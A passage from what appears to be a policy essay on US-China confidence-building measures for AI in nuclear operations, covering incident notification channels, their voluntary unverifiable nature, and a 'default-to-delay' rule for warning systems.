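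An AI channel could start the same way, with notices of large drone-swarm exercises or of software faults that had caused a false alarm. Governments would be reluctant to report faults that an enemy could try to cause again, but they might agree to do so after fixing them. Stokes and Remler (2026) suggest moving talks on AI in nuclear operations to working-level experts, who would be the right people to decide how much detail a notice needs.

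Nobody could enforce the dialogue and incident channel agreed in September. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, describes them as voluntary measures to reduce secrecy, with no means of verification. Bessent defended them as a move "from opaque to more transparency". Some Chinese experts use similar language, and Tsinghua CISS has published a call for competition "grounded in transparency and predictability". But neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals by Sisson and Jiang.

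A government could also act alone. Nazir and Imtiaz describe a design rule called "default-to-delay", under which a nuclear warning system slows down and requires more checks when it receives unusual data. China could announce that it follows this rule without revealing what counts as unusual. This would carry some risk because an enemy might feed the system strange data to delay a response. That risk is smallest for a country whose weapons can survive an attack, so China's willingness to make the announcement would also hint at how confident it is that it can wait.
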